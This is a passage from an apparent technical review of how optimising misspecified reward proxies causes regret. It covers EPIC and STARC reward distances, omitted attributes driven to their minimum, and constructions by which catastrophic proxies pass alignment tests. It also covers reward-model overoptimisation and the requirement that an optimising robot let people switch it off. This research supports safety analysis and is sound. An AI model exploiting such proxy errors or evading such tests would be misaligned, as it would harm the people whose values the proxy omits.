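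If the proxy scores the earlier options worth 10, 9 and 0 at 5, 9 and −1,000, their sums are 5, 1 and 1,010 respectively. The proxy overrates none of them, so the limit is the smallest sum, 1. The optimiser loses exactly this much by picking the option worth 9. The uniform error is 1,000, so the uniform bound would allow a loss of 2,000.

Underestimates are harmless as long as at least one good option keeps a roughly accurate score. But the optimiser will pick a bad option if that option's score is overestimated enough to win, and one such error among a million options is enough.

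Buckman and colleagues apply the theorem to agents that learn a policy from a fixed set of recorded experience. An agent that takes its estimates at face value needs data about every policy, since any policy it knows little about might look better than it is. Even practically unlimited data from a near-optimal policy may not help, because the data leave the value of other policies uncertain. Buckman and colleagues expect this problem to be common. Most tasks have far more bad policies than good ones, and the data rarely cover most of them, so the agent will probably overrate several policies and pick a bad one. They did not measure how often these conditions hold, but they cite several studies that found overestimation in deep reinforcement learning, typically along with poor performance.

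Their remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. Suppose an agent estimates one policy's value at 8, give or take 1, and another's at 9, give or take 9. If it ignores the uncertainty, it picks the second, which may be worth nothing. A fully pessimistic agent scores the policies at 7 and 0 and picks the first, which is worth at least 7. With a full penalty, the regret bound no longer depends on overestimates, and a good guarantee requires only one good policy whose value is known accurately. But the agent passes over policies that might be much better when it has little data about them.

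### Large errors that cost nothing

An optimiser can also choose correctly with a proxy that is far off in both directions. In *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2024), Banerjee and Gopalan study agents that choose repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. Each agent fits a simple model to the rewards it sees, but no version of the model matches the true rewards.

In the main example, the model assumes that option 1 always pays three times as much as option 2. The true rewards are 20 and 18. Even the closest version of the model, with rewards of 28.5 and 9.5, is wrong by 8.5 on both options, so the 2ε rule would allow a loss of up to 17. But the agent loses nothing once it acts on the model, however often it has tried each option, because every version it could fit to these rewards ranks option 1 first. For example, if it had tried only option 2, it would estimate the rewards at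 54 and 18 and still choose correctly.

The agent chooses correctly because the model's built-in assumption happens to favour the better option. If the true rewards were instead 18 for option 1 and 20 for option 2, the agent would still choose option 1 every time and lose 2 per round, and more data would not help.

Banerjee and Gopalan give an exact test for linear models, which predict rewards as weighted sums of known features. For a model with d adjustable weights, the test uses every set of d options that determines the weights, and fits the model perfectly to only those options. If every one of these fits ranks the truly best option first, so does every fit to any mixture of the options. In the example, d is 1, and one perfect fit gives rewards of 20 and 6.67, while the other gives 54 and 18.

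For problems that pass this test, they prove that two standard learning algorithms have total regret that grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Earlier work had shown that on some problems, a model error of ρ causes a loss proportional to ρ in every round. The two results are compatible because the earlier one covers the worst problem with a given error, while the test picks out problems where the error leaves the top choice unchanged. Applying the test requires the true rewards, so it can be used to explain why a bad model works, but not to show in advance that it will.

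### How the shape of the peak affects the loss

The regret from a given error also depends on how sharply true utility falls away from its peak. Suppose an optimiser chooses a number x, and true utility is −½hx². The best choice is x = 0, and a larger h means a sharper peak. The proxy is −½hx² + bx, where b is a small error in slope. The proxy's maximum is at x = b/h, where the regret is b²/(2h).

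| Curvature h | Distance the optimiser moves when b = 1 | Regret when b = 1 | Regret if the optimiser moves a distance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 0.125 |

With the same error in slope, the optimiser loses 16 times as much utility at the flat peak as at the sharp one. This is compatible with the test that Wentworth sketched in his exchange with Turner, where he suggested that utility stays near its maximum if constraints allow the world to vary only in directions where the peak is flat. The last column of the table shows that moving a fixed distance along a flat direction loses little utility. But an optimiser with a fixed error in slope moves much further along a flat direction, because true utility falls slowly there, and the extra distance more than cancels the gentler fall.

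Which column applies depends on whether outside constraints limit the optimiser. If they keep x between −1 and 1, the optimiser with the flat peak stops at x = 1 and loses only 0.125. Without them, it goes on to x = 4 and loses 2. Small errors along a dimension where people are expected to be nearly indifferent are therefore not necessarily safe.

The 2ε bound gives no guarantee if x can be any number, because the error bx then has no upper limit. Regret is still finite because the true loss grows with the square of x and eventually exceeds the error. Small uniform error is therefore sufficient for low regret but not necessary. The calculation assumes that true utility has the same curvature at every x the optimiser reaches, and Wentworth said that his version of this model had a very long list of problems.

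### EPIC: comparing reward functions in any environment

Uniform error also counts differences in scale and potential shaping, which do not affect behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* defines a distance that ignores both, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

EPIC first adjusts each reward function R to cancel any shaping. For a step from state s to state s′, it takes R's reward for the step, adds γ times the average reward for a random step out of s′, and subtracts the average reward for a random step out of s. It then subtracts a constant to make the overall average zero. If shaping adds a bonus for entering s′, it also lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by a matching amount, so the two cancel.

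It then calculates the correlation, ρ, between the adjusted functions on steps drawn from a chosen coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exact opposites.

For a finite environment, the regret from optimising the proxy is at most 16·K·‖R‖·D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the steps that optimised policies take. If an optimal policy for either function takes some step with probability 0.2 at some moment, and the coverage distribution gives that step a probability of 0.001, K must be at least 200. If the coverage distribution leaves out such a step, no K is large enough and the guarantee fails.

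The bound requires extremely high accuracy. With the best possible coverage (K = 1), a reward size of 1 and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss below 2 means keeping the distance below 0.00125, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.99999. Average agreement has to be nearly perfect because optimisation may concentrate on the few steps where the functions disagree.

In practice, EPIC distances predict performance much better than this bound suggests, as long as the coverage is broad. The EPIC paper tests this in a simulated maze where an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. It compares several learned reward functions with the true one, trains agents on each, and measures how well the agents do under the true reward. It also tests a reward function called Mirage, which was built to defeat the method. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where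 the reward is higher than at the goal.

| Reward function used in training | EPIC distance, steps from random behaviour | EPIC distance, steps from random and expert behaviour | True return (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations (scores states only) | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
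| Learned from demonstrations (scores states and actions) | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Measured on steps from random behaviour, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any learned function, yet agents trained on it do about as badly as those trained on the worst learned function. Random exploration rarely reaches the spot where Mirage is wrong. An expert heading for the goal is even less likely to go there, and the distance on expert steps alone is only 0.00005. The error shows up in the mixture of expert and random behaviour because the expert gets past the wall and the random behaviour then wanders off the usual route.

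### STARC: a distance tied to regret in one environment

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound limits regret relative to the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when the best policy is only slightly better than the worst.

Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). The first step in comparing two reward functions this way is to choose any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and work out the long-run value of each state under it for each function. Each action's reward then becomes its expected reward, minus the value of the current state, plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This removes shaping and any differences in how a reward function spreads rewards over an action's possible results. For example, if an action leads equally often to two states, a reward of 1 for either has the same average as a reward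 of 2 for one and 0 for the other. The last step is to divide each adjusted function by its size and measure the distance between the results.

Skalse and colleagues prove bounds on how much true return an agent can lose by switching to a policy with an equal or higher proxy return. If d is the distance between the proxy and the true reward function under any STARC distance, the loss is at most U·d times the range of true returns from the worst policy to the best. U is a constant that depends on the environment and the chosen version of the distance. For any two reward functions, at least one such switch loses at least L·d times that range, where L is a smaller constant. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Both proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reach every state.

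Both bounds have a geometric explanation. We can describe each policy by how often it takes each possible step, with later steps discounted. Its total reward is the sum of these frequencies, weighted by the reward for each step. A reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of policies, and the best policy is the one furthest along it. The worst-case regret grows with the angle between the directions of the true reward and the proxy, and every STARC distance matches that angle to within constant factors.

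EPIC has no such lower bound. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* notes that no distance can have one across all environments, because if an environment moves the agent at random regardless of its actions, every policy earns the same expected reward and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem because it takes the environment's dynamics into account. To predict how a reward function will perform in a new environment, a designer must therefore measure the distance again with the new dynamics.

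Skalse and colleagues also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.78, and a STARC distance built from the same kind of norm reached 0.86. The choice of norm also mattered, and one unusual combination reduced the correlation for EPIC's adjustment to 0.05.

Estimates are less reliable in large environments. Skalse and colleagues estimated the STARC distance from samples in a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movement. They got 0.90 for a reward function that differed from the true one only by shaping, for which the correct distance is 0, and 1.71 for the exact negative of the true reward. They attribute the excess to sampling noise, which can only increase the estimate because the calculation sums absolute values. The estimates still put the reward functions in the expected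 order, which is enough to choose among candidates but not to tell whether any candidate's distance is below a tolerance threshold.

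## Objectives that leave out something of value

The guarantees above require a proxy that is roughly right at every outcome the optimiser can reach. A proxy that leaves out something people value is badly wrong wherever that thing is very scarce, and optimisation tends to make it scarce. Several of the minds Yudkowsky imagined have objectives with this kind of omission, and Turner suggested that competition for resources could make it ruinous. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically and works out when the loss has no limit.

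### Attributes and a shared resource

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. True utility rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Each attribute has a minimum value.

People cannot have as much as they like of everything, because all the attributes draw on a limited resource such as money, time or attention. A constraint function C gives the amount of the resource that a state uses, minus the amount available, so only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. Increasing any attribute uses more of the resource.

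The designer writes a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them. A robot, meaning any AI agent, starts from the present state and changes it continuously until the proxy is as high as possible. The model doesn't specify the path the robot takes, so the results apply to any optimisation method that continues until the proxy can rise no further.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

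### Where optimisation ends up

If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound. If one were above its bound, the robot could reduce it slightly without changing the proxy's score, then use the freed resource to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so the state could not have been the proxy's maximum. This holds however small the gain in the proxy is and however much true utility falls.

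In the recommender example, the best state has 5 of each attribute, for a true utility of 20. A robot that maximises the sum of only two of the four attributes raises each to 7.07 and leaves the other two at zero, for a true utility of 14.1. The true utility would be 17.3 if the proxy left out one attribute, and 10, still half the maximum, if it left out three.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate this example, starting with high diversity and well-being. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting level. This happens whichever two attributes they include in the proxy.

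In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth points out that the argument also covers some proxies that are only correlated with what people want. Suppose people care only about x, and the designer uses y as the objective because the two have usually risen together. If x and y draw on the same resource, a robot that maximises y still drives x to its minimum, and the correlation disappears.

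### The same proxy from two starting points

Neth gives a smaller example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). A state is possible if neither attribute is below zero and 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of an attribute uses up twice as much of the limit of 20 as the one before. True utility is x + y. It is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64.

Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy includes only happiness. The robot ends with no beauty and a happiness of log₂ 19, about 4.25, wherever it starts.

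| Start (happiness, beauty) | True utility at the start | True utility at the end | Change | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 | 2.40 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 | 2.40 |

Both rows have the same proxy, optimiser and final state, but people who start at (3, 3) lose and people who start at (2, 2) gain slightly. If an outcome counts as bad when it is worse than the starting point, a standard similar to the one Laidlaw and colleagues use, the omission is tolerable only from starts worth less than 4.25. Regret, however, is the same from both starts.

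The outcome also depends on when the robot stops. Both starting points leave some of the resource unused, and a robot that uses this first raises true utility before lowering it. From (2, 2), it can raise happiness to 4 while beauty stays at 2, which increases true utility from 4 to 6. It then gives up both units of beauty to gain the last 0.25 of happiness. From (3, 3), true utility can rise from 6 to 6.58 before it falls.

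All of this assumes that the robot can cut beauty without affecting happiness. Suppose instead that people can have at most two units of happiness for each unit of beauty. The robot then stops at (4, 2), with a true utility of 6, because cutting beauty further would also lower happiness. Leaving something out is much safer when the things in the proxy depend on it. In the published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one referee made the related complaint that the results depend heavily on assuming that utility and resource use rise with every attribute.

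### How far an omitted attribute can fall

In Neth's example, beauty cannot fall below zero. Changing this limit greatly changes the calculated result. Negative values represent ugliness, and the best attainable utility is 6.64 in every row.

| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness at the end | True utility at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 2.40 |
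| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | 12.32 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 | 102.32 |

Between the second row and the last, the robot gives up 100 more units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness. This is consistent with the rule that regret is at most twice the uniform error. The proxy's error comes entirely from beauty, so once we add the constant that makes the proxy fit best, its uniform error is half of beauty's range. That is about 2.1 when the minimum beauty is zero and about 52 when it is −100. Regret can therefore be at most 4.25 in the first case and 104.25 in the second, and in the second the robot comes close to the limit.

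Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that such losses can grow without limit if a particular set of states is compact for every level of true utility, u. The set contains all the states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u, ignoring the lower bounds. It is compact if it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.

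According to the theorem, this condition holds if and only if, for every level u, every proxy, and every attribute the proxy leaves out, there is a number B such that optimisation ends with true utility at or below u whenever that attribute's lower bound is below B.

The number B depends on u, so a worse disaster requires an attribute that can fall further. In the happiness example, true utility ends at zero or below only if beauty can fall to about −4.3. The theorem therefore does not imply that leaving something out is always disastrous. If no omitted attribute can fall far, the loss may be modest. But one omitted attribute that can fall far enough is sufficient for disaster.

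The proof of harm uses compactness, which guarantees that, among the possible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. If the omitted attribute can fall further from its level in that state, the robot can trade some of it for a higher score. Any state with a higher score must be worth less than u, and a robot that optimises completely ends up in such a state.

Neth also gives a case where compactness fails. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The robot can exchange each unit of x for a unit of y, which people value twice as much, so every exchange raises true utility. The robot puts everything into y and reaches the best attainable state, so omitting x from the proxy loses no true utility.

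Diminishing returns rule out cases like this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resource this uses. They prove that the set is always compact if three things hold:

- each attribute contributes to utility and to resource use separately from the others;
- its sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and shrinks towards zero;
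- the cost of a further unit never drops below some fixed minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite the theorem to explain their recommender simulation, but the simulation's formula doesn't quite fit the theorem. The formula squares diversity, so pushing diversity below zero would use up the resource instead of freeing it. The robot would therefore stop lowering diversity at zero, however low the lower bound was. The simulation can illustrate a decline in true utility, but not an unlimited one.

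### When an omission makes things worse

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail. It is too weak in one respect. The happiness example satisfies it, but a robot that starts at (2, 2) leaves people better off because beauty can't fall any lower. Compactness doesn't account for the lower bounds, so it doesn't determine whether optimisation does harm in a particular world.

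In another respect, the compactness condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If no state is worth less than some number m, then every state that satisfies the resource constraint is worth at least m. The quantities in those states can decrease without limit, so the set is not compact. Neth illustrates this by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which keeps all the values between 0 and 1 and ranks the states in the same order. Compactness now fails, but the robot ends in the same corner, and people who started at (3, 3) still end up worse off. Neth finds it implausible that proxies could do harm only if there were no limit to how bad things can get. He adds that unbounded utility functions cause other problems in decisions under uncertainty.

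This second objection is compatible with the theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when the loss can be arbitrarily large, which is impossible if the utility function has a lower bound. Neth argues that a limited loss can still be serious, and the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best attainable state has at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. The robot then cannot reach a best state, because it drives every omitted attribute to its lower bound. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its lower bound now, and every possible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the present one. The robot's final state is then worse than the present state.

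Neth illustrates Actual Balance with a university department that maximises the number of papers it publishes. Trading a little significance for many more papers might be worthwhile. But if no number of insignificant papers would be as good as what the department produces now, maximising the number will eventually make its research worse.

| Example | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance | Result of optimising the proxy |
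|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and beauty, from (3, 3) | Holds | Holds | True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 |
| Happiness and beauty, from (2, 2) | Holds | Fails | True utility rises from 4 to 4.25, short of 6.64 |
| Constraint x + y ≤ 5, utility x + 2y, from (2, 2) | Fails | Fails | True utility rises from 6 to 10, the best attainable |

The conditions give the right answer in all three cases, but Actual Balance can fail even when optimisation does harm. Suppose the happiness example has a third attribute, z, so that the constraint is 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 20, true utility is x + y + z, and the starting point is (2, 2, 2). If y falls to zero, x and z can still rise to about 3.25 each, which gives a true utility of about 6.5, more than the starting value of 6. The same is true if z falls to zero instead, so Actual Balance fails. But a robot that maximises x drives both y and z to zero, which lowers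 true utility from 6 to about 4.17.

Neither condition measures how much value is lost. Actual Balance depends only on how people rank states, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. Neth counts this as an advantage because both conditions make sense even to someone who doubts that value has an exact numerical scale, but it is a limitation when judging how much error is tolerable. When true utility is x + y, the robot's final state is worth 4.25 and the best state is worth 6.64. On the squeezed scale, the same two states are worth 0.986 and 0.999. Minimal Balance holds in both cases, although the loss in the second is only about 1% of the scale.

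Neth measures the loss in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the same as regret, and actual proxy loss is the fall in true utility from the starting point. Ideal loss also sets a limit on how much utility is worth giving up for a better objective. In the happiness example, people should find and maximise the true utility function instead of using the proxy if doing so lowers utility by less than 2.40.

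### Holding attributes fixed and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider several ways to prevent the harm. They keep the compactness condition and also assume that utility has diminishing returns and that the resource constraint is convex, which means that a mixture of two possible states is also possible.

The simplest remedy is a robot that takes the full state into account and keeps every omitted attribute at its present level. If the designer makes the proxy equal to true utility with those attributes fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the happiness example, people who start at (3, 3) would reach a utility of 6.58, and people who start at (2, 2) would reach 6.

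The robot would need to know about everything the designer left out in order to hold it constant, and holding it constant can be undesirable. One NeurIPS referee gave the example of a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy. The robot would have to keep cutting the tree to keep its height the same.

People could instead check on the robot at regular intervals, then replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This alone gives no guarantee, because between two checks the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which changes attributes no more than a given gain in the proxy requires.

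With an efficient robot, the designer should put the most sensitive attributes into the proxy. At (4, 1) in the happiness example, another unit of beauty uses 2 units of the resource and another unit of happiness uses 16, so the proxy should be beauty. The robot first uses the remaining resource to raise beauty to 2, which raises true utility from 5 to 6. It then trades happiness for beauty, which increases true utility until both reach 3.32. If nobody intervenes, it continues until happiness is zero and beauty is 4.25.

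The guarantee therefore covers only a region around the current state, and people have to change the proxy before the robot leaves that region. A faster robot needs more frequent checks. According to a summary of the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, the frequency matters even though every change in the model is reversible.

Combining the two remedies can lead to the best state. At each check, people choose a proxy with only two attributes, the most and the least sensitive, and the robot holds the others fixed. Suppose the recommender starts with 3 for revenue, 3 for engagement, 6 for diversity and 6 for well-being, for a true utility of 18. The robot first evens out one low attribute and one high one, also using the spare resource, which raises true utility to 19.49. Evening out the other two raises it to 19.97. Two more rounds bring all four attributes to 5 and true utility to 20.

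Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove these results but don't test the remedies in their simulation. The proofs also require people to work out the sensitivities, for which they must know both the true utility function and the resource constraint. As the same referee objected, people who knew the true utility function could give it to the robot. Neth adds that every attribute may need a place in the proxy at some point, so people would have to be able to measure all of them, but people usually use a proxy because measurement is difficult.

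Neth suggests a less demanding approach, which he calls chill optimisation. People need to know only whether life is getting better or worse. They let the robot maximise the best proxy they have, stop it when things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee any improvement, because true utility could fall from the beginning. It also works only if the robot lets people switch it off, and if they notice the decline in time and identify its cause. If the loss of beauty took years to show, the robot could already have reached the corner by the time anyone stopped it.

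## How much error a test of the objective can miss

A designer who suspects that a proxy is wrong can test it before an optimiser uses it. In Cross and colleagues' model of such a test, researchers train an agent and check that its utility function, g, is close enough to the human one, f. If g passes, they deploy the agent, and its power to optimise then grows without limit. Cross and colleagues consider three kinds of world, each with its own test, and work out how strict each test must be to keep out every utility function that would lead to disaster.

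### What makes a proxy catastrophic

The Boltzmann optimiser shifts probability towards high-scoring outcomes gradually as its power, k, increases. The definition of an optimiser also allows one that puts all the probability on a single top-scoring outcome as soon as k is above zero.

An optimiser must concentrate probability near g's maximum and also bring the expected value of g close to that maximum as its power grows without limit. The two requirements are equivalent if g is bounded, as it is in all the results below. Without an upper bound, an optimiser could keep raising the expected value by giving a tiny chance to ever more valuable outcomes while leaving almost all the probability on worthless ones.

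Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic, without the η, if it is η-catastrophic with η equal to the lowest true utility of any outcome. The harm must occur under every optimiser and from every starting distribution. Suppose the agent at the railway junction scores both the crash and the best setting at 1. One optimiser could settle on the crash and another on the best setting, so the agent's proxy is not catastrophic. But a Boltzmann optimiser that starts from equal probabilities would crash the trains half the time. A test that rejects every catastrophic proxy can therefore pass other proxies that do great harm under some optimisers.

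### Worlds with finitely many outcomes

In the first test, g may differ from f on at most a fraction β of the outcomes. Both functions use the 0-to-1 scale from the railway example.

If no attainable outcome has the maximum value of 1, a catastrophic proxy passes the test whenever β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of outcomes. Raising the score of f's worst outcome to 1 produces such a proxy, because no other outcome scores as high and every optimiser therefore selects the worst one. If β is below 1/|X|, the test allows no disagreement with f, so only f itself passes.

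The railway junction has four settings, and the best is worth 0.9, so one wrong score in four is enough. Each additional switch doubles the number of settings and halves that fraction.

The threshold is higher when some outcomes are perfect. Because g cannot exceed 1, the overrated crash can at best tie with a perfect outcome that keeps its correct score, and some optimisers will then choose the perfect outcome. A catastrophic proxy must therefore lower the score of every perfect outcome as well as raise the score of a bad one. If f takes at least three different values, the threshold is the number of perfect outcomes plus one, divided by |X|.

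| Switches | Settings | Threshold for β if no setting is perfect | Threshold for β if a quarter are perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.098% | 25.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.000095% | 25.0% |

Cross and colleagues see this result as slightly more optimistic, because people who regard more outcomes as perfect can tolerate more error. But the improvement depends on exact ties at the top of the scale. If the perfect settings were worth 0.99 instead of 1, the values in the last column would fall to those in the third, because a crash scored at 1 would outscore them all. The same would happen if the agent's function could give scores above 1.

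The power needed to make the crash likely grows slowly with the number of settings. Suppose a Boltzmann optimiser starts with equal probabilities, and the agent scores the crash at 1 and every other setting at 0.9 or less. With ten switches, the crash has at least half the probability once k reaches about 69. Twenty switches give about a thousand times as many settings, but k only has to double to about 139, so the crash being one setting among a million gives little protection if the optimiser's power keeps growing.

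### A thin spike in a continuous world

The second kind of world has n quantities, each with any value from 0 to 1. They could be the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a closed space. Both f and g are continuous (they have no sudden jumps), and each reaches 0 somewhere and 1 somewhere else.

This test has two settings. The first, α, is the largest gap between f and g that the researchers are willing to ignore. The second, β, limits how often larger gaps may occur. If the researchers draw outcomes from a chosen sampling distribution, the probability of a gap above α must be below β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every f and all values of α and β above zero, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes the test.

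Their construction adds a thin spike to f. Suppose there is one quantity, sampling is uniform, α is 0.1 and β is 0.01.

1. Clip f so that it never goes below 0.05 or above 0.95. This changes no value by more than 0.05, which is within the tolerance, and the outcomes people like best now score 0.95.
2. At an outcome b that people value at 0, add a narrow spike that rises to 1.
3. Somewhere else, add a narrow dip to 0, so that the function still covers the full range.
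4. Make the spike and the dip 0.004 wide each. Large gaps then have a probability of at most 0.008, and the proxy passes.

Only b scores 1, so every optimiser ends up close to b. True utility is continuous, so it is close to 0 there.

With many quantities, the spike can have a small volume without being narrow. In ten dimensions, a ball with a radius of 0.1 is a fifth as wide as the world but fills only about 2.6 ten-billionths of it. A spike and a dip, each of that size, would pass a uniform test with β set to one in a billion.

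The theorem holds for any sampling distribution that spreads its probability continuously, with none on single points. If the researchers tested only the worst outcome, the proxy would have to be roughly right there, so it could not be fully catastrophic. But the proxy could still have a spike right beside that outcome, which would bring true utility as close to 0 as the spike's designer wanted.

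### The right attributes with the wrong weights

The third test rules out the omissions discussed in the previous section, because it ensures that the agent's function rises with every attribute that people value. It doesn't ensure that the function weighs those attributes correctly. In a simple case that Neth gives, somebody who knows which attributes matter, but not how much, might add them up with equal weights.

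The Pareto frontier is the set of attainable states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. A function that rises with every attribute always has its maximum on the frontier, because in any other state one attribute could rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that if the attributes have a limited range, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some state on the frontier is worth η or less. Their proof shows that for any state on the frontier, there is a function that rises with every attribute and has its only maximum there.

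In their example, an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and has learned to value the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer but more satisfying meals. Some proxy that values both attributes leads the agent to the end of the frontier with the most meals and no satisfaction.

To see how wrong the weights must be, suppose both attributes run from 0 to 1 and the budget allows any combination in which their squares add up to at most 1. The agent maximises w × meals + satisfaction, where the correct weight is w = 1. The last two columns give the true utility reached as a share of the best attainable, first if true utility is the sum of the attributes and then if it is their product.

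| Weight on meals, w | Meals | Satisfaction | Share of best value (sum) | Share of best value (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 83% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 77% | 20% |
| End of the frontier | 1 | 0 | 71% | 0% |

Doubling a weight does modest damage in either case. A tenfold error is serious if meals are worthless without satisfaction, but much less so if the two simply add up. No fixed weight in this example puts the maximum at the end of the frontier, but the test also allows functions of other shapes, such as meals plus half the cube of satisfaction. This function always rises with satisfaction, yet its maximum is at one unit of meals and no satisfaction, because the first bit of satisfaction adds less to the score than the lost meals take away.

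The frontier also limits the harm. The restaurant agent will never choose the state with no food and no customers, because that state is not on the frontier. A proxy of this kind can reach the worst state only if, compared with each other attainable state, the worst state is better on at least one attribute and worse on another. Cross and colleagues consider such worlds possible but not very natural. If one attainable state were best on every attribute, the frontier would contain only that state and errors in the weights would not matter. They regard this case as equally unnatural.

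### Whether training would produce such a proxy

All three results prove that bad proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and say the proxy with the spike is not particularly natural. They expect that, under a strict test, the most natural proxies will be well aligned with people's values.

In the railway junction example, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test, but most proxies with one error do not cause a crash. Suppose one of the agent's four scores is wrong, each is equally likely to be the wrong one, and the wrong score is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent chooses the crash only if the crash has the wrong score and that score is above 0.9, which has a probability of 2.5%. The probability would be higher if errors were concentrated on bad outcomes, which is plausible because training data may contain few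 crashes. If the wrong score always belonged to the crash, the probability would be 10%.

A real estimate requires a probability distribution over the functions that training might produce. One candidate is a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to functions that shorter programs can compute. There is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, this corresponds to the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Cross and colleagues point out that this choice can make the probability of a given function as large or as small as one likes.

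For example, a machine could read a string of random bits and output a catastrophic proxy unless the first ten bits are all zeros. If they are, it runs the remaining bits as an ordinary program. This machine can still run every program, but it outputs the catastrophic proxy at least 99.9% of the time. Replacing that proxy with a harmless one would make catastrophe very unlikely. Estimating the chance of catastrophe from a simplicity prior therefore requires justifying a particular machine as a model of training.

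The standard reply to this problem, which Neth (2022) discusses in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, is that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. This helps little with a spike, because data from ordinary outcomes can make the priors agree about those outcomes, but two functions that differ only where there are no data fit the data equally well.

Trained networks make uneven errors without being designed to. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 points from a known curve. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. Regret is at most twice the uniform error, and the curve spans about 3 units between its lowest and highest points, so an optimiser that maximised the network's output would lose at most about an eighth of that range.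 The error is concentrated in a small region, as in the spike construction, but it is far too small to be catastrophic.

Reward models for language models provide more direct evidence. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models on the judgements of a larger one, which stood in for true utility. They counted a response as a serious error if the small model scored it above the average ordinary response but the larger model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below. They then compared two ways of finding such responses on 128 prompts.

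The first method, ordinary overoptimisation, trained a language model against the small reward model for three times as long as gave the best results. It produced serious errors on 1.3% of the test prompts. The rate was 7.6% on a looser criterion, which required only that the two reward models rank a pair of responses in opposite orders. The second method trained a language model to find responses that the target scored highly and another small reward model scored low. It produced a serious error on every test prompt.

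Every test prompt therefore allowed serious errors, but ordinary optimisation seldom reached them. This supports the distinction between whether errors exist and how likely an optimiser is to reach them. The support is limited because a response only had to score above average to count, whereas a catastrophic proxy gives its highest score to a bad outcome. A more powerful optimiser might also reach more of the errors that the directed search found.

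### Why sampling cannot certify a small uniform error

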